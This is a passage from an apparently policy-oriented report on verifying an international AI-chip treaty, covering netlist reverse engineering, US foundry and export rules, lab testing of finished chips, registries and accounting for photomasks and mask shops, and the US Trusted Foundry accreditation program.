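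The extracted netlist is a huge, mostly unlabelled collection of logic gates, and software has to work out which ones form multipliers, adders and control circuits. A method called GNN-RE does this with a graph neural network. It treats gates as points and wires as lines connecting them, and learns to label each gate from the gates around it.

*Wrong Code, Right Structure* (2026) builds on GNN-RE by adding training examples made from circuit code that a language model wrote, including imperfect code. Software turns the code into gates, labels each gate with the module it came from, then removes the boundaries between modules. The network must recover the labels from features that include each gate's neighbourhood up to two connections away. Generated examples could help inspectors because companies rarely share real netlists, but a cheater's circuit might look nothing like the training examples.

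*RELIC-GNN* (2025) looks for state registers, the small memories that record which step a control circuit has reached. It can handle netlists of millions of gates. Separating control circuits from data circuits would be a useful first step, but an inspector still wouldn't know whether the data circuits multiply matrices or compress video.

*ReVEAL* (2025) comes closer to what inspectors need. Its purpose is to verify multipliers after design software has optimized them, which often blurs the boundaries between their parts. The method examines small groups of gates and looks for those that behave like adders. A full adder, for example, takes three bits a, b and c and produces

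sum = a XOR b XOR c

carry = 1 if at least two of the three bits are 1

so the inputs 1, 1 and 0 give a sum of 0 and a carry of 1. A multiplier contains many of these adders, because it has to add up many partial products. Inspectors could use the same approach to find multipliers that a designer had labelled as something else, then count them.

No published experiment appears to have identified the function of a full modern accelerator. If half of the H100's 80 billion transistors formed logic gates with four transistors each, the chip would have 10 billion gates, a thousand times as many as a 10-million-gate netlist. The task is more manageable than the gate count suggests because an inspector can work out what one compute block does and then check that the others are identical.

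Experiments on physical chips are even further behind. Karadağ and colleagues reviewed 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, 87 of them about recovering netlists from chips. Most papers that named a manufacturing process covered chips from 180 down to 28 nanometres. Only four dealt with the fin-shaped transistors that leading chips began to use around 2012, and none with the newer kind that followed around 2022. The reviewers also tried to reproduce results from all 30 sets of published tools and data, but succeeded with only seven. The tools they could obtain ran, but binaries, datasets or correct answers to check against were missing.

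High accuracy figures in this field often come from tiny circuits. Karadağ and colleagues list a 2021 FPGA experiment with a reported accuracy of 100% on a 3-bit adder. Another, from 2025, recovered nearly all the lookup tables (the FPGA's basic logic elements) in circuits of two to four bits, with a reported functional accuracy of 92%. These results are a poor guide to how well the software would work on an accelerator.

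A treaty would also need software that classifies whole chips accurately. Mislabelling 5% of a chip's gates might not matter, because a grid of 16,000 multipliers would still stand out, but misclassifying 1% of the chips would matter a great deal. Suppose inspectors screen 10,000 designs, of which 100 are accelerators, and the software is right 99% of the time for both groups. It flags 99 accelerators and 99 other chips, so half the alarms are false. It also misses one accelerator, which is the worse problem because a cheater with a copy of the software could keep changing a design until it passed. Inspectors should therefore use the software to choose designs for closer review, and also review some of the designs it clears.

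### Reading the circuit description

The most intrusive evidence is the code that describes the circuit. It contains the designer's names for signals and modules, shows how the parts work together, and would be extremely useful to a competitor. Inspectors should not trust the names or comments, but they can use existing design software to check that the code describes the same logic as the netlist. If it does, they can use the code to understand the actual circuit.

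Even the code may not show what a chip is for. A processor built for scientific simulations also multiplies matrices, and its owner can run AI software on it. The treaty would have to either limit capacity regardless of a chip's declared purpose or allow an exemption that depends on monitoring how people use the chip.

Reviewers could clear most designs by checking their size, manufacturing process and memory interfaces. They could then examine the layouts of large or repetitive chips, and reserve the netlist and code for disputed cases and a small random sample.

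### What the Foundry Due Diligence Rule asks

The United States already requires chip factories to do a simpler version of this classification. The Foundry Due Diligence Rule took effect in January 2025, after chips made by TSMC reached the Chinese company Huawei through another firm. It was meant to stop customers from understating a chip's performance to get around export controls.

Under an earlier rule, foundries had to treat a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign. The Bureau of Industry and Security found that chips with fewer transistors could still exceed its performance limits. A customer could also order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and pay another company to package it into a product that exceeded those limits.

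The bureau was doubtful about asking foundries to judge the design files, because contracts might forbid them to analyse the files and a chip's performance can be hard to work out from its file. It preferred two facts that companies could verify: the manufacturing process, which the foundry knows, and the transistor count, which the foundry and the packager can work out together. The bureau's concerns are also relevant to a treaty registry, though inspectors would have a legal right to read the files and more time to study them.

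The rule applies to logic chips made on 16/14-nanometre processes or finer, or with transistors that are not flat. When a foundry or packaging company wants to export one, it must presume that the chip is a controlled data-centre chip and follow the licensing rules for such chips. The original rule allowed three ways to overcome the presumption:

- The designer is on the bureau's approved list or meets the conditions for an "authorized" designer.
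- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that the transistor count is low enough.
- An approved packaging company makes the same attestation.

The limit is 30 billion transistors for the whole package. If the package has no high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. Counting transistors across the whole package prevents a customer from evading the limit by splitting an accelerator into small dies, at least if the dies all end up in the same package.

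The first approved list had 33 designers, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple, and 24 packagers were also approved. An authorized designer had to be headquartered in Taiwan or certain partner countries, have no parent company in Macau or an embargoed country, and agree to give the foundry information about itself. The foundry gives the bureau a quarterly report of the designer's details, the products and the quantity sold. It also fills in a vetting form that asks, for example, whether the final destination is a freight forwarder or whether anyone seems to be overpaying.

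Under the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, a 16-nanometre chip that isn't for AI may still need a licence if no acceptable party will vouch for it, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*. A treaty registry would also catch non-AI chips if it treated missing paperwork as evidence that a chip is an accelerator.

Copying the approved lists into a treaty between rivals would be a mistake. The American system saves work by trusting companies that the US government has vetted, but China would have little reason to accept Nvidia's word about a chip, and the United States would have little reason to accept Huawei's. Treaty inspectors could adopt the transistor formula and the quarterly reports, but they would have to check every company's designs by the same method.

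### The rule in late 2026

The rule is still in force, with two changes. Designers in partner countries originally had until 13 April 2026 to apply for approval to keep their authorized status. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that date to 31 December 2026. After the deadline, an applicant may count as authorized for only 180 days from the date it applied, so a company that applied on the last day would have until late June 2027 to get approval. Kevin Wolf, a former US export-control official, told S&P Global that the extension preserved the status quo for allied designers.

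The second change is stricter. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, gives designers fewer ways to overcome the presumption if they are in places that need a licence for advanced AI chips. It also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to those places. The location of a parent company's headquarters can matter too, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

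The approved-packager route was restricted most, according to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in a South Korean trade newspaper. The aim was to stop Chinese companies from ordering advanced chips through shell companies in third countries. The article warns that Samsung's foundry and Korean packagers could lose business. CSIS had earlier advised Chinese designers to use non-Chinese approved packagers, which suggests the route was useful to them. The bureau evidently decided that a reliable transistor count was not enough if it did not know who was behind the order.

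### Testing finished chips in an independent laboratory

A separate US rule from January 2026 adds measurements of real chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of licence applications to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X from the United States to China and Macau. Officials previously refused such applications by default. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

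An independent laboratory must review every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory may test only a sample of the chips, but it chooses the sample itself so that the exporter can't submit only chips that would pass. It confirms that four figures are no higher than the exporter declared: total processing performance (TPP), memory bandwidth, the bandwidth of the chip's connections to other devices, and the memory capacity of the package. The exporter then files the laboratory's certificate with the bureau.

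The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in any party to the sale. No company from China or another embargoed country may control it. The bureau can withdraw a laboratory's qualification at any time. A treaty could keep most of these conditions but would need laboratories that both sides trust, perhaps with staff from each country watching the same test.

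Laboratory results would be most useful alongside the layout. Suppose the layout shows seven of the grids described earlier, worth about 5,500 TPP, but the finished chip measures only 2,360, the output of three grids. The other four might be defective, or the company might have switched them off and plan to switch them on after the sale. A laboratory without the layout could pass the chip without knowing that the extra capacity existed, and the layout alone would not show how many of the grids worked.

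### Chips designed to stay below a limit

MIRI's treaty drafters are right that today's leading AI chips are easy to identify by their memory and matrix circuits. An H100 looks very different from a phone processor in almost every kind of evidence. But the drafters also say that chip designs will change, and under a treaty, a cheater could read the definition of an AI chip and design around it.

Suppose the treaty covered any package with high-bandwidth memory or more than 30 billion transistors. On the process with 100 million transistors per mm², a 290 mm² die would count as 29 billion. A company could put one of these dies in each package, connect it to ordinary graphics memory, and mount three packages on a board. The board would have about as many transistors as an H100, but none of its packages would meet the definition. The board would probably be slower than an H100 and use more power,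 but a government that could not get H100s might still want it.

*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that hundreds of small chips are a poor substitute for one H100, because delays and memory limits waste much of their capacity. Even with AI chips, the largest decentralized training run had reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model. Plan A estimates that training one leading model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. These are good reasons not to worry about phones, but they are less reassuring about chips designed to work together in one data centre.

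The best approach is to combine several limits. PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak* lists the US limits on total processing performance (TPP) and on performance density, which is roughly TPP divided by die area. The strictest category covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if their performance density is 5.92 or more.

An accelerator with a TPP of 9,600 on 800 mm² has a density of 12. If the company divides it into four chips, each has a TPP of 2,400 on 200 mm². That is below 4,800, but the density is still 12, so the chips remain in the strictest category. To get below 5.92, each chip would have to be larger than 405 mm², and the four together would use about twice as much silicon as the original. The company could instead avoid both tests by making seven chips of about 1,370 TPP each, but it would have to connect all seven to match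 the original's performance.

Limits on memory and connections would make that harder. The January 2026 rule counts the bandwidth of all memory connected to the chip, including ordinary graphics memory, so switching from high-bandwidth memory to graphics memory would not hide the bandwidth. It also requires the laboratory to measure the chip's connections to other devices, which the seven small chips would need to work as one. Each extra limit leaves a cheater with a worse chip but will also catch more legitimate products, so crossing one limit should lead to a closer review rather than an automatic ban.

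Governments can also revise the limits. The United States set its first performance limits in October 2022 and tightened them in October 2023, after learning that some chips the limits didn't cover were nearly as good for training AI models. In that time, a large chip designer could ship more than a million accelerators. Revision could be slower under a treaty if a government whose companies benefited from the loophole had a veto. The treaty should therefore let its technical body change the limits at short notice, within bounds that members agree in advance.

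A registry would make such revisions more useful, because inspectors could apply a new limit to designs already on file and find out which factories had the masks. They would still need custody records to find the chips already sold. They could also set the limit for close review at half the limit for a controlled chip. A cheater avoiding that review would then need more than twice as many chips for the same capacity, plus the memory, boards and connections for all of them.

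## Bringing every mask shop under the registry

Inspectors could classify every registered design correctly and still miss a chip if someone made its masks without filing an entry. The registry therefore has to cover every shop that can supply a declared factory, and inspectors need a way to check each shop's reports.

### Captive and merchant shops

A captive mask shop belongs to a chipmaker and mainly supplies that company's factories. A merchant shop is an independent business that sells masks to chipmakers and designers. The table lists the main makers and what is publicly known about them.

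| Mask maker | Kind | Location | Masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Captive | Taiwan | Masks for its own foundry |
| Samsung | Captive | South Korea | Keeps advanced masks in-house, buys some simple ones |
| Intel | Captive | United States | Expanding in EUV and High NA |
| SMIC | Captive | China | Deep-ultraviolet only |
| Tekscend | Merchant | Five plants in Asia, two in Europe, one in the US | Old processes through to EUV |
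| Photronics | Merchant | Three plants each in Taiwan and the US, two each in China and Europe, one in South Korea | Chips and screens, with EUV for research |
| Dai Nippon Printing (DNP) | Merchant | Japan, with joint ventures abroad | Chips |
| Shenzhen Newway and Shenzhen Qingyi | Merchant | China | Compete with Photronics in chips, screens or both |

Tekscend is the largest merchant, with 37.8% of merchant sales in 2024, according to Envalith's *Tekscend Photomask Corp*. It plans a third plant in Icheon, South Korea. Photronics had about 636 customers in its 2025 financial year.

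Captive shops held 64% of the photomask market by value in 2018, according to *Renaissance in the Photomask Market* by SEMI, the chip equipment industry's trade association. Photronics describes a recent shift of production towards merchant shops, so the captive share has probably fallen since then. SEMI sells a newer breakdown of captive and merchant shops across seven regions in its *Photomask Market Characterization Report* (2026).

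Market value is a poor guide to how many masks each group makes, however, so a registry would need to count the masks themselves. SEMI put worldwide mask revenue at $5.56 billion for 2024, but captive shops do not sell most of their masks, so someone has to estimate their value. Semiconductor Engineering's *Expert Panel Sees History Of Continuous Photomask Innovations As Key* (2025) reports on a panel where Chan-Uk Jeon, who once ran mask development at Samsung and now works for Tekscend, said nobody knows the price of a mask for the most advanced products. According to the same panel, EUV masks cost about six times as much as ordinary ones.

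### Which masks chipmakers keep for themselves

Chipmakers are outsourcing more masks, but mostly the simpler ones. In September 2025, Samsung reportedly ordered masks from an outside supplier for the first time, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Outsources Photomasks for the First Time* (2025). The order went to Photronics' Korean subsidiary and covered coarser layers of memory chips, to free Samsung's own shop for finer work. Samsung thought these masks would reveal few secrets. It could still make them more cheaply itself, so it evidently outsourced them mainly because it lacked capacity. An advanced memory chip now needs more than 60 masks, up from 30 or 40.

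The pattern continued in 2026. In November, *AI boom drives photomask outsourcing despite IP fears, Tekscend says* (Wang, 2026) reported that demand for AI was pushing more memory masks to merchants, while manufacturers kept their most advanced EUV masks in-house. Tekscend profits from outsourcing, so it has a reason to exaggerate the trend, but no obvious reason to exaggerate what its customers keep in-house. In July, *Intel expands production of photomasks in California* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Intel was expanding mask production in the state, with a focus on EUV and High NA.

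Merchant shops make some EUV masks. Tekscend sells them, and Photronics has supplied them for research while it waits for a merchant market to develop. But TSMC, which makes the H100, has its own mask shops, so a treaty on AI chips would depend heavily on records from such captive shops.

### How independent the records are

A merchant gives inspectors a second set of records, which a factory could not falsify without the merchant's help.

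Some merchants might be willing to help customers evade the registry. Five customers provide half of Photronics' revenue. In the quarter to May 2026, about 14% of revenue came from a related party, meaning one with links to the company's ownership or management, according to Photronics' *Form 10-Q* (2026). DNP and Photronics compete in most of the world but are partners in Taiwan and China, so their records there are not independent of each other. Before relying on a merchant's invoices, inspectors should ask who owns it and who its largest customers are.

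Most of Photronics' customers use more than one mask supplier, so a factory could divide a secret chip's masks among three suppliers and none would see the whole set. To prevent this, the treaty should forbid suppliers from shipping a mask until the buyer names the registered design it belongs to. The buyer would then have to list the secret chip's masks under another chip's design, which would appear to have too many masks.

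Orders for coarse masks could reveal a secret chip even if its EUV masks never left the factory. A chip needs coarse layers as well as fine ones, so a factory that normally buys its coarse masks would have to either order them from a merchant shop or make the whole set itself. Inspectors should therefore ask why a captive shop made a mask of a kind that the factory usually buys.

When a captive mask shop supplies its own company's factory, that company makes the masks, uses them and keeps both sets of records. To hide a mask set, the company could delete the same 89 plates from the shop's shipping log and the factory's receiving log. The two logs would still match, so inspectors would learn little by comparing them. The United States already accredits some defence suppliers, but accreditation would not resolve this problem between rival governments.

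Inspectors could station staff at the captive shop's exits to count plates, and could copy data directly from its machines. TSMC, which made 12,682 products for 534 customers in 2025, would need the most attention. If every product had its own set of 30 to 89 masks, TSMC's factories would have had between 380,000 and 1.1 million masks, though shared masks would lower the total.

Nearly all of those masks would be older than the treaty, so nobody would have filed a record when they were made. Factories would need a deadline, perhaps six months, to register their existing masks. After that, nobody could excuse an unlisted mask as old stock. Inspectors could check the old entries gradually, starting with masks for large chips.

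### Blanks, writers and inspection machines

Even a captive shop has to buy materials and machines from other companies, and inspectors could use those companies' sales records. Every mask starts as a blank, a polished plate with the necessary films already on it. Photronics buys most of its blanks from Japanese and South Korean suppliers. The best-known makers of EUV blanks are Hoya and AGC, both Japanese. Hoya also makes finished masks, so the registry would have to treat a transfer from its blank business to its mask business as a sale.

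The shop then draws the pattern with a mask writer. Older electron-beam writers draw one small shape at a time, while multi-beam writers use many beams at once. MarketPublishers' *Global Multi-beam Mask Writer Competitive Landscape Professional Research Report 2025* (2025) lists only two makers of multi-beam writers, IMS Nanofabrication of Austria and NuFlare of Japan. An older Semiconductor Engineering panel, *Luminary Panel Sees Multi-Beam Mask Writers And Curvilinear Masks Key To 193i*, also mentioned two suppliers.

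Multi-beam mask writers are a good place to look for hidden EUV masks. *12th eBeam initiative survey* (Fujimura and Willis, 2024) reports that 95% of the industry experts surveyed agreed that EUV masks need these machines. Fujimura had already said that they were making practically all production EUV masks, according to TechInsights' *eBeam Initiative Survey Reports EUV Fueling Photomask Industry Growth*. Two companies supply the machines, so a treaty body could trace every one from its delivery records.

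There seems to be no public count of these machines worldwide, but they were still rare in November 2024, when Tekscend and IMS announced Europe's first, in Dresden. In 2020, mask makers reported an average writing time of about 12 hours on multi-beam machines, so one machine running all year could write roughly 720 masks. Twenty secret EUV masks would occupy it for about ten days, and the shop would have to explain those days or invent other work to account for them.

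The suppliers are not fully independent of the shops, though. In 2023 Intel sold TSMC about 10% of IMS and kept a majority, so two of the companies inspectors would most want to check had stakes in a supplier whose delivery records the inspectors would use. Inspectors should compare those records with customs data and the machines they find on site.

Inspection machines are harder to use as a check. The best-known suppliers are Lasertec of Japan and KLA of the United States. Experts surveyed in 2023 estimated that only 30% of EUV masks went through actinic inspection, which examines the mask with EUV light, and they expected the share to reach 63% by 2026. A missing actinic record may therefore mean only that the shop used another method. If a mask has no inspection record at all, inspectors should ask how the shop knew it would work.

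### Balancing blanks against masks

Every blank that enters a shop has to leave as a mask, leave as scrap, go back to the supplier or stay in stock. Inspectors can therefore check a shop's records with a simple sum:

unexplained = opening stock + purchases − masks delivered − scrap − closing stock

The figures below are invented for a medium-sized shop over three months. The scrap figure matches the industry's reported yield in 2019, when about 94% of masks were usable.

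| Item | Plates |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 400 |
| Purchases | 2,000 |
| Masks delivered | 1,900 |
| Scrap | 121 |
| Closing stock | 350 |
| Unexplained | 29 |

The 29 plates might all have innocent explanations. Engineers may have used 14 to write test patterns for calibrating their machines, without recording them as masks. Another nine may have been inside machines during the count, and the shop may have returned four faulty blanks. A technician may have broken the remaining two, or the supplier may have counted a delivery in the wrong month.

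Two plates are too few to make a chip from scratch, but they could change an existing one. Taalas needs only two new metal masks to put a different AI model on its chip, and one altered mask might disconnect a safeguard. The balance would probably expose a secret set of 89 masks, but a small remainder wouldn't rule out a secret revision.

A shop could also hide good masks by calling them scrap. In the example, an extra 89 plates in the scrap column would reduce the apparent yield from 94% to 90%, which inspectors might notice. Good EUV masks would be easier to hide because many more EUV masks fail. Mask makers reported an EUV yield of 74% in 2019. At that rate, a shop that delivered 1,000 good EUV masks would scrap about 351. If 20 of those were good, the true yield would be 75.5%, and no inspector could detect the difference from the percentage alone. The shop should therefore keep rejected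 plates until inspectors have seen them, then destroy them.

If the supplier engraved a serial number on every blank, inspectors could tell from the balance which two plates were missing and search for them. They would need to track perhaps 600,000 plates a year for the whole industry, based on the 2020 output of about 560,000 masks. Serial numbers would not help inspectors detect blanks from an undeclared supplier, or old plates that someone had stripped and recoated.

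The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a now-defunct chip export rule, set similar accounting requirements for companies. It would have let exporters ship AI chips to certain manufacturers and warehouses without individual licences, provided they accounted for the controlled items entering and leaving each site and updated their records at least every six months. Updates every six months would be too slow for masks, since a shop may deliver the first ones within a day of receiving the design. A mask shop would have to report each blank when it is used, and inspectors could do a physical count every few months.

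### Where an unregistered mask could come from

A factory that wanted an unregistered mask would have four main sources, each of which would leave different evidence.

| Source | Most likely evidence |
|---|---|
| An undeclared mask shop | Purchases of writers, blanks and replacement parts |
| An extra copy from a declared shop | A missing blank and unexplained writing time |
| An import | Shipping and customs records, or a plate with no local order |
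| A retired mask | A plate in use that the registry lists as retired or destroyed |

An undeclared shop would take time to build. Photronics usually has to order some writing and inspection machines at least 12 months ahead, and it relies on a small number of suppliers. If the shop had to make EUV masks, inspectors could check the customers of IMS and NuFlare against the list of declared shops. Masks for older processes are a bigger problem, because shops can make them with older electron-beam machines or lasers. A government could buy these second-hand or might already own some.

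The extra copy is probably the easiest to arrange, because the shop already has the data and knows that the mask works. A copy can't produce a new design, so it would matter little if the treaty only controlled which chips a factory makes. But under a production cap, the factory could print the legal number of accelerators with the registered mask and more with the copy, and the registered mask's usage record would stay within the cap.

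Honest factories also need copies of masks. On the *Semiconductor Engineering* panel, the lithography expert Harry Levinson said that factories need several EUV masks for the same layer because each must spend time out of use for cleaning and requalification. EUV masks also wear out quickly. A second copy is therefore not a sign of cheating if the registry lists it. The registry should link all copies of a mask to the same mask data and add up their use.

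Imported masks would be hard to catch at a border. A standard plate is a quarter of an inch thick and weighs about a third of a kilogram, so a set of 89 would weigh about 29 kg without its protective boxes. Photronics earns 82% of its revenue outside the United States, so a crate of masks on an international flight is ordinary freight. The best check would be for the exporting shop and the receiving factory to separately report every plate. That check would fail if the exporter was outside the treaty, and inspectors would then have to find the mask in the factory.

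Reusing a retired mask would require no new blank or writing time, so the checks on mask shops would not catch it. Inspectors would have to watch the old mask being destroyed or find it back in a scanner.

### Export controls and China's mask shops

Export controls cover some of the same supply chain, so their licence records could help inspectors find undeclared mask shops. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about 40 countries coordinate export controls, lists EUV mask blanks and precise mask writers. National rules have sometimes been less thorough. In early 2023, SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions* criticised a new agreement between the United States, Japan and the Netherlands for leaving mask-related tools unrestricted. Governments have tightened chip controls several times since then, so this criticism may no longer apply.

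Controls can also apply to the design files. The defunct Commerce Department rule covered certain chip technology if a company headquartered in China, or another place under a US arms embargo, had developed it to produce a mask. So in some cases, a Chinese company that designed an AI chip with American software could have needed a US licence before sending the files to a foreign mask shop. A registry could collect the company's tape-out entry at the same time.

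China would not need to import all the masks for its advanced chips. SMIC has its own mask shop, and its 7-nanometre process uses only deep-ultraviolet light. As long as Chinese factories cannot print with EUV, they have no use for EUV masks, so inspectors could not monitor Chinese production by tracking EUV blanks. Inspectors would also need records of ordinary blanks and older mask writers, even though there are many more of these.

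Little public information exists on how many advanced masks China can make. Photronics has two plants in China, and its joint venture with DNP is based in Xiamen. Photronics lists the two Shenzhen companies as competitors, but it also makes masks for screens, so the list does not show that either can make masks for advanced chips. A treaty body would have to visit the plants and see which machines they had.

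The joint venture's plant operates under Chinese law but has American and Japanese owners, so its records could be unusually valuable because no single government could easily falsify them. However, Photronics must follow regulations that forbid business with certain countries and customers. If those rules prevent it from serving Chinese AI chipmakers, the masks of most interest to inspectors will come from purely Chinese shops. Export controls may then have made verification harder by pushing those orders away from suppliers that foreign inspectors could check more easily.

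### The move to 12-inch masks

The mask industry is about to replace some of its equipment, which could make registration easier. ASML and TSMC announced on 8 September 2026 that they would lead a move to larger EUV masks, and ASML (2026) said the same day that Samsung would join. In a third announcement, with Intel, ASML (2026) said the new "12-inch" masks measure 6 by 12 inches, so they have twice the area of the present 6-inch square masks.

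The larger plate would let High NA scanners print the largest AI chips without stitching, as The Next Web's *TSMC backs ASML's plan for bigger masks* explains.

TSMC was the only one of the three chipmakers to give a schedule, according to Chen (2026), in *ASML lines up Intel, TSMC and Samsung behind 12-inch masks*. It plans to start High NA production in 2030 with 6-inch masks. By 2031 it wants to have a pilot line for 12-inch masks and to have started qualification, which tests whether the new equipment is ready for production. Full readiness should follow by 2033, according to Huang (2026), in *TSMC, ASML's 2031 photomask target*. Schedules for new chip equipment often slip, so 2033 may be optimistic.

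The companies want the new format for cheaper and faster production, and their announcements mention no treaty. But someone has to design new blanks, writers, inspection machines and carrying boxes for it, and scanners that can hold the larger plate. Governments could ask for registration features while engineers are still drawing up the standards. Three would be especially useful:

- The blank supplier engraves a permanent, machine-readable number on every plate.
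- The writer reads the number and files a signed record of the time and a cryptographic commitment to the pattern it drew.
- The scanner reads the number before each job and refuses a mask that has no registry entry.

The factory and mask shop would then have much less paperwork and much less opportunity to falsify it. The registry could also list every 12-inch mask, starting with the first one made, because there would be no old stock, whereas a registry of 6-inch masks would have to start with hundreds of thousands of existing plates.

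The scanner lock would be the hardest of the three to get accepted. A software fault or a lost connection to the registry could stop a factory whose scanners each print more than 100 wafers an hour. Chipmakers might also fear that a rival government would use the lock to close their factories. A scanner that recorded an unregistered mask and kept working would be less disruptive, but inspectors would need to see the record promptly.

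Built-in registration would miss much, at least at first. Intel uses High NA for only some layers, and a chip of the 2030s would probably still need dozens of ordinary 6-inch masks. The factory couldn't complete the chip without its 12-inch mask, so registering that one mask would reveal that the chip existed, but changes to the 6-inch masks would go unrecorded. A cheater could also use only 6-inch masks and accept smaller chips, stitched exposures or an older process. Built-in registration would not affect SMIC's deep-ultraviolet chips.

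Governments also have less time than the 2033 date suggests, because equipment makers will need settled standards well before the 2031 pilot line. ASML says Intel has been working on the larger format with mask makers and automation suppliers for more than three years. The engraved number would be a sensible first request because it is cheap and should cause little controversy. For 6-inch masks, the treaty body could ask IMS and NuFlare to add signed records to the multi-beam writers already in use. That might need only a software update, and it would cover most EUV masks years before the first 12-inch mask reached a factory.

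## Accrediting mask and chip suppliers under the US Trusted Foundry Program

A treaty body would have to decide which mask shops to rely on and how closely to supervise them. The closest working example is the Trusted Foundry Program, through which the US Department of Defense approves companies that design and make custom chips for military and intelligence systems. The program covers mask shops as well as factories, but it protects the customer from a bad supplier, while treaty inspectors would have to protect outsiders from a customer and supplier who were cheating together.

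### From one trusted factory to a list of suppliers

*A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (Blessing, 2025) traces the program to 2003, when Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Wolfowitz called for a strategy to secure trusted chips. Production was moving to Asia, and officials feared that a foreign factory might steal a military design or tamper with it.

The program began in 2004 with one supplier, IBM, under a contract managed by the National Security Agency (NSA). No other US-based company could make the most advanced chips the government needed. In 2006 the Department of Defense began adding companies with older manufacturing processes, according to *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (Mak 2015), testimony to Congress by its auditor, the Government Accountability Office. The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), an agency within the department, accredits these suppliers.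 By 2016 DMEA had also taken over the NSA's part of the program.

According to DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program*, the agency accredits suppliers for design, aggregation (combining several designs in one production run), brokerage, mask making, wafer fabrication, post-processing, packaging and testing. A site may hold accreditation for one service and not another. Sandia National Laboratories, for example, was already accredited for design when it gained accreditation for fabrication, according to its announcement *Sandia receives DoD ‘trusted foundry’ accreditation*.

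Mak counted 64 accredited suppliers in August 2014, of which 16 could make wafers. By October 2016 there were 78. In October 2017 only two sites were accredited to make masks: GlobalFoundries' factory in Essex Junction, Vermont, formerly IBM's, and Photronics' plant in Allen, Texas. IBM kept a separate accreditation in Essex Junction for preparing mask data. The list of accredited suppliers may have changed since then.

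DMEA was also listed among its own accredited suppliers in 2017, for design, fabrication, packaging and testing. Judging its own work is probably acceptable for an agency that also represents the customer, but it would not be acceptable for a treaty body, so a treaty body should not make chips.

### What a supplier has to show

Applicants need security clearances for their staff and buildings, systems for controlling quality and changes, and a plan for tracking every item through the plant. The strictest level, Category 1A, in effect requires a facility cleared for secret work. That excludes most foreign factories, according to *New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017), a paper from the US defence industry association NDIA. A few foreign sites have qualified at some level, including a packaging plant in Quebec and a chip factory in Sydney.

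A supplier's ownership also matters. The main investor in GlobalFoundries was Mubadala, an investment arm of the United Arab Emirates government. When GlobalFoundries bought IBM's factories in 2015, the US committee that reviews foreign investment had to approve the sale, and the department moved IBM's contract to GlobalFoundries' American subsidiary. Mak told Congress that future access to the technology was still uncertain.

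DMEA reviews each accreditation every year, under the Department of Defense's *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2024). A supplier that lost its accreditation could no longer make custom chips for critical military systems without special approval, but it could still sell to everyone else. Accreditation doesn't guarantee orders, as Blessing notes, so losing it may matter little to some companies. A treaty would have to bar mask shops that lost accreditation from supplying declared factories.

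### How an accredited job runs

Many suppliers run an ordinary commercial line beside the trusted one, and the customer must ask for the trusted one. Suppose a defence contractor needs a custom radar chip. The contractor signs and encrypts the finished layout and sends it to the foundry. Staff there decrypt the file and prepare the mask data, and the mask shop makes and inspects the masks. Security procedures protect the data at each step. The wafers then go to accredited packaging and test companies.

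NDIA explains that on a commercial line, someone could copy the design from the decrypted layout, the mask data, microscope images of the finished masks or stray wafers. An attacker could then alter the stolen layout and slip it back into the mask shop, perhaps when the factory orders a replacement for a worn mask.

DMEA expects suppliers to maintain a chain of custody for both classified and unclassified chips. Masks and rejected plates need the same care, because either would reveal the design. But the Department of Defense's newest instruction on the subject, *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025), doesn't mention masks, so the rules for storing and destroying them are presumably in DMEA's criteria and each supplier's custody plan. A treaty would need to publish such rules, because inspectors from different countries would have to apply them consistently.

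### Coverage, cost and access to leading processes

The program has worked least well for the most advanced chips, which are the ones an AI treaty would cover. Industry officials told government auditors that customers rarely used accredited suppliers other than IBM, mainly because those suppliers' processes were too old. Mak criticised the department for guarding against tampering and leaks but not against the loss of its only advanced supplier.

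In 2005 the Defense Science Board, the Defense Department's panel of outside advisers, found that the department had "no overall vision" of its future chip needs. The board told the department to work out which chips required trusted sources and how many it would need, according to the National Academies' *The Growing Threat to Air Force Mission-Critical Electronics* (2019).

By 2017 the finest process in the program was 32 nanometres, while commercial foundries were offering 14 and 16. GlobalFoundries announced in 2018 that it would not develop anything finer than 12. That October, the Potomac Institute's *Trusted State-of-the-Art Foundry Access* (2018) warned that the department could soon lose its only advanced trusted supplier and had no plan for this. GlobalFoundries' factory in Malta, New York, later gained Category 1A status for its 12-nanometre process, as reported in Electronics360's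 *GlobalFoundries becomes DoD trusted supplier* (2023), but by then TSMC was making the H100 on a much finer process.

In 2017 another Defense Science Board task force rejected the idea of the government building its own factory as too expensive, according to Circuits Assembly's *DoD Task Force Says No to Trusted Foundry*. The task force recommended finding ways to use commercial foundries without relying exclusively on trust.

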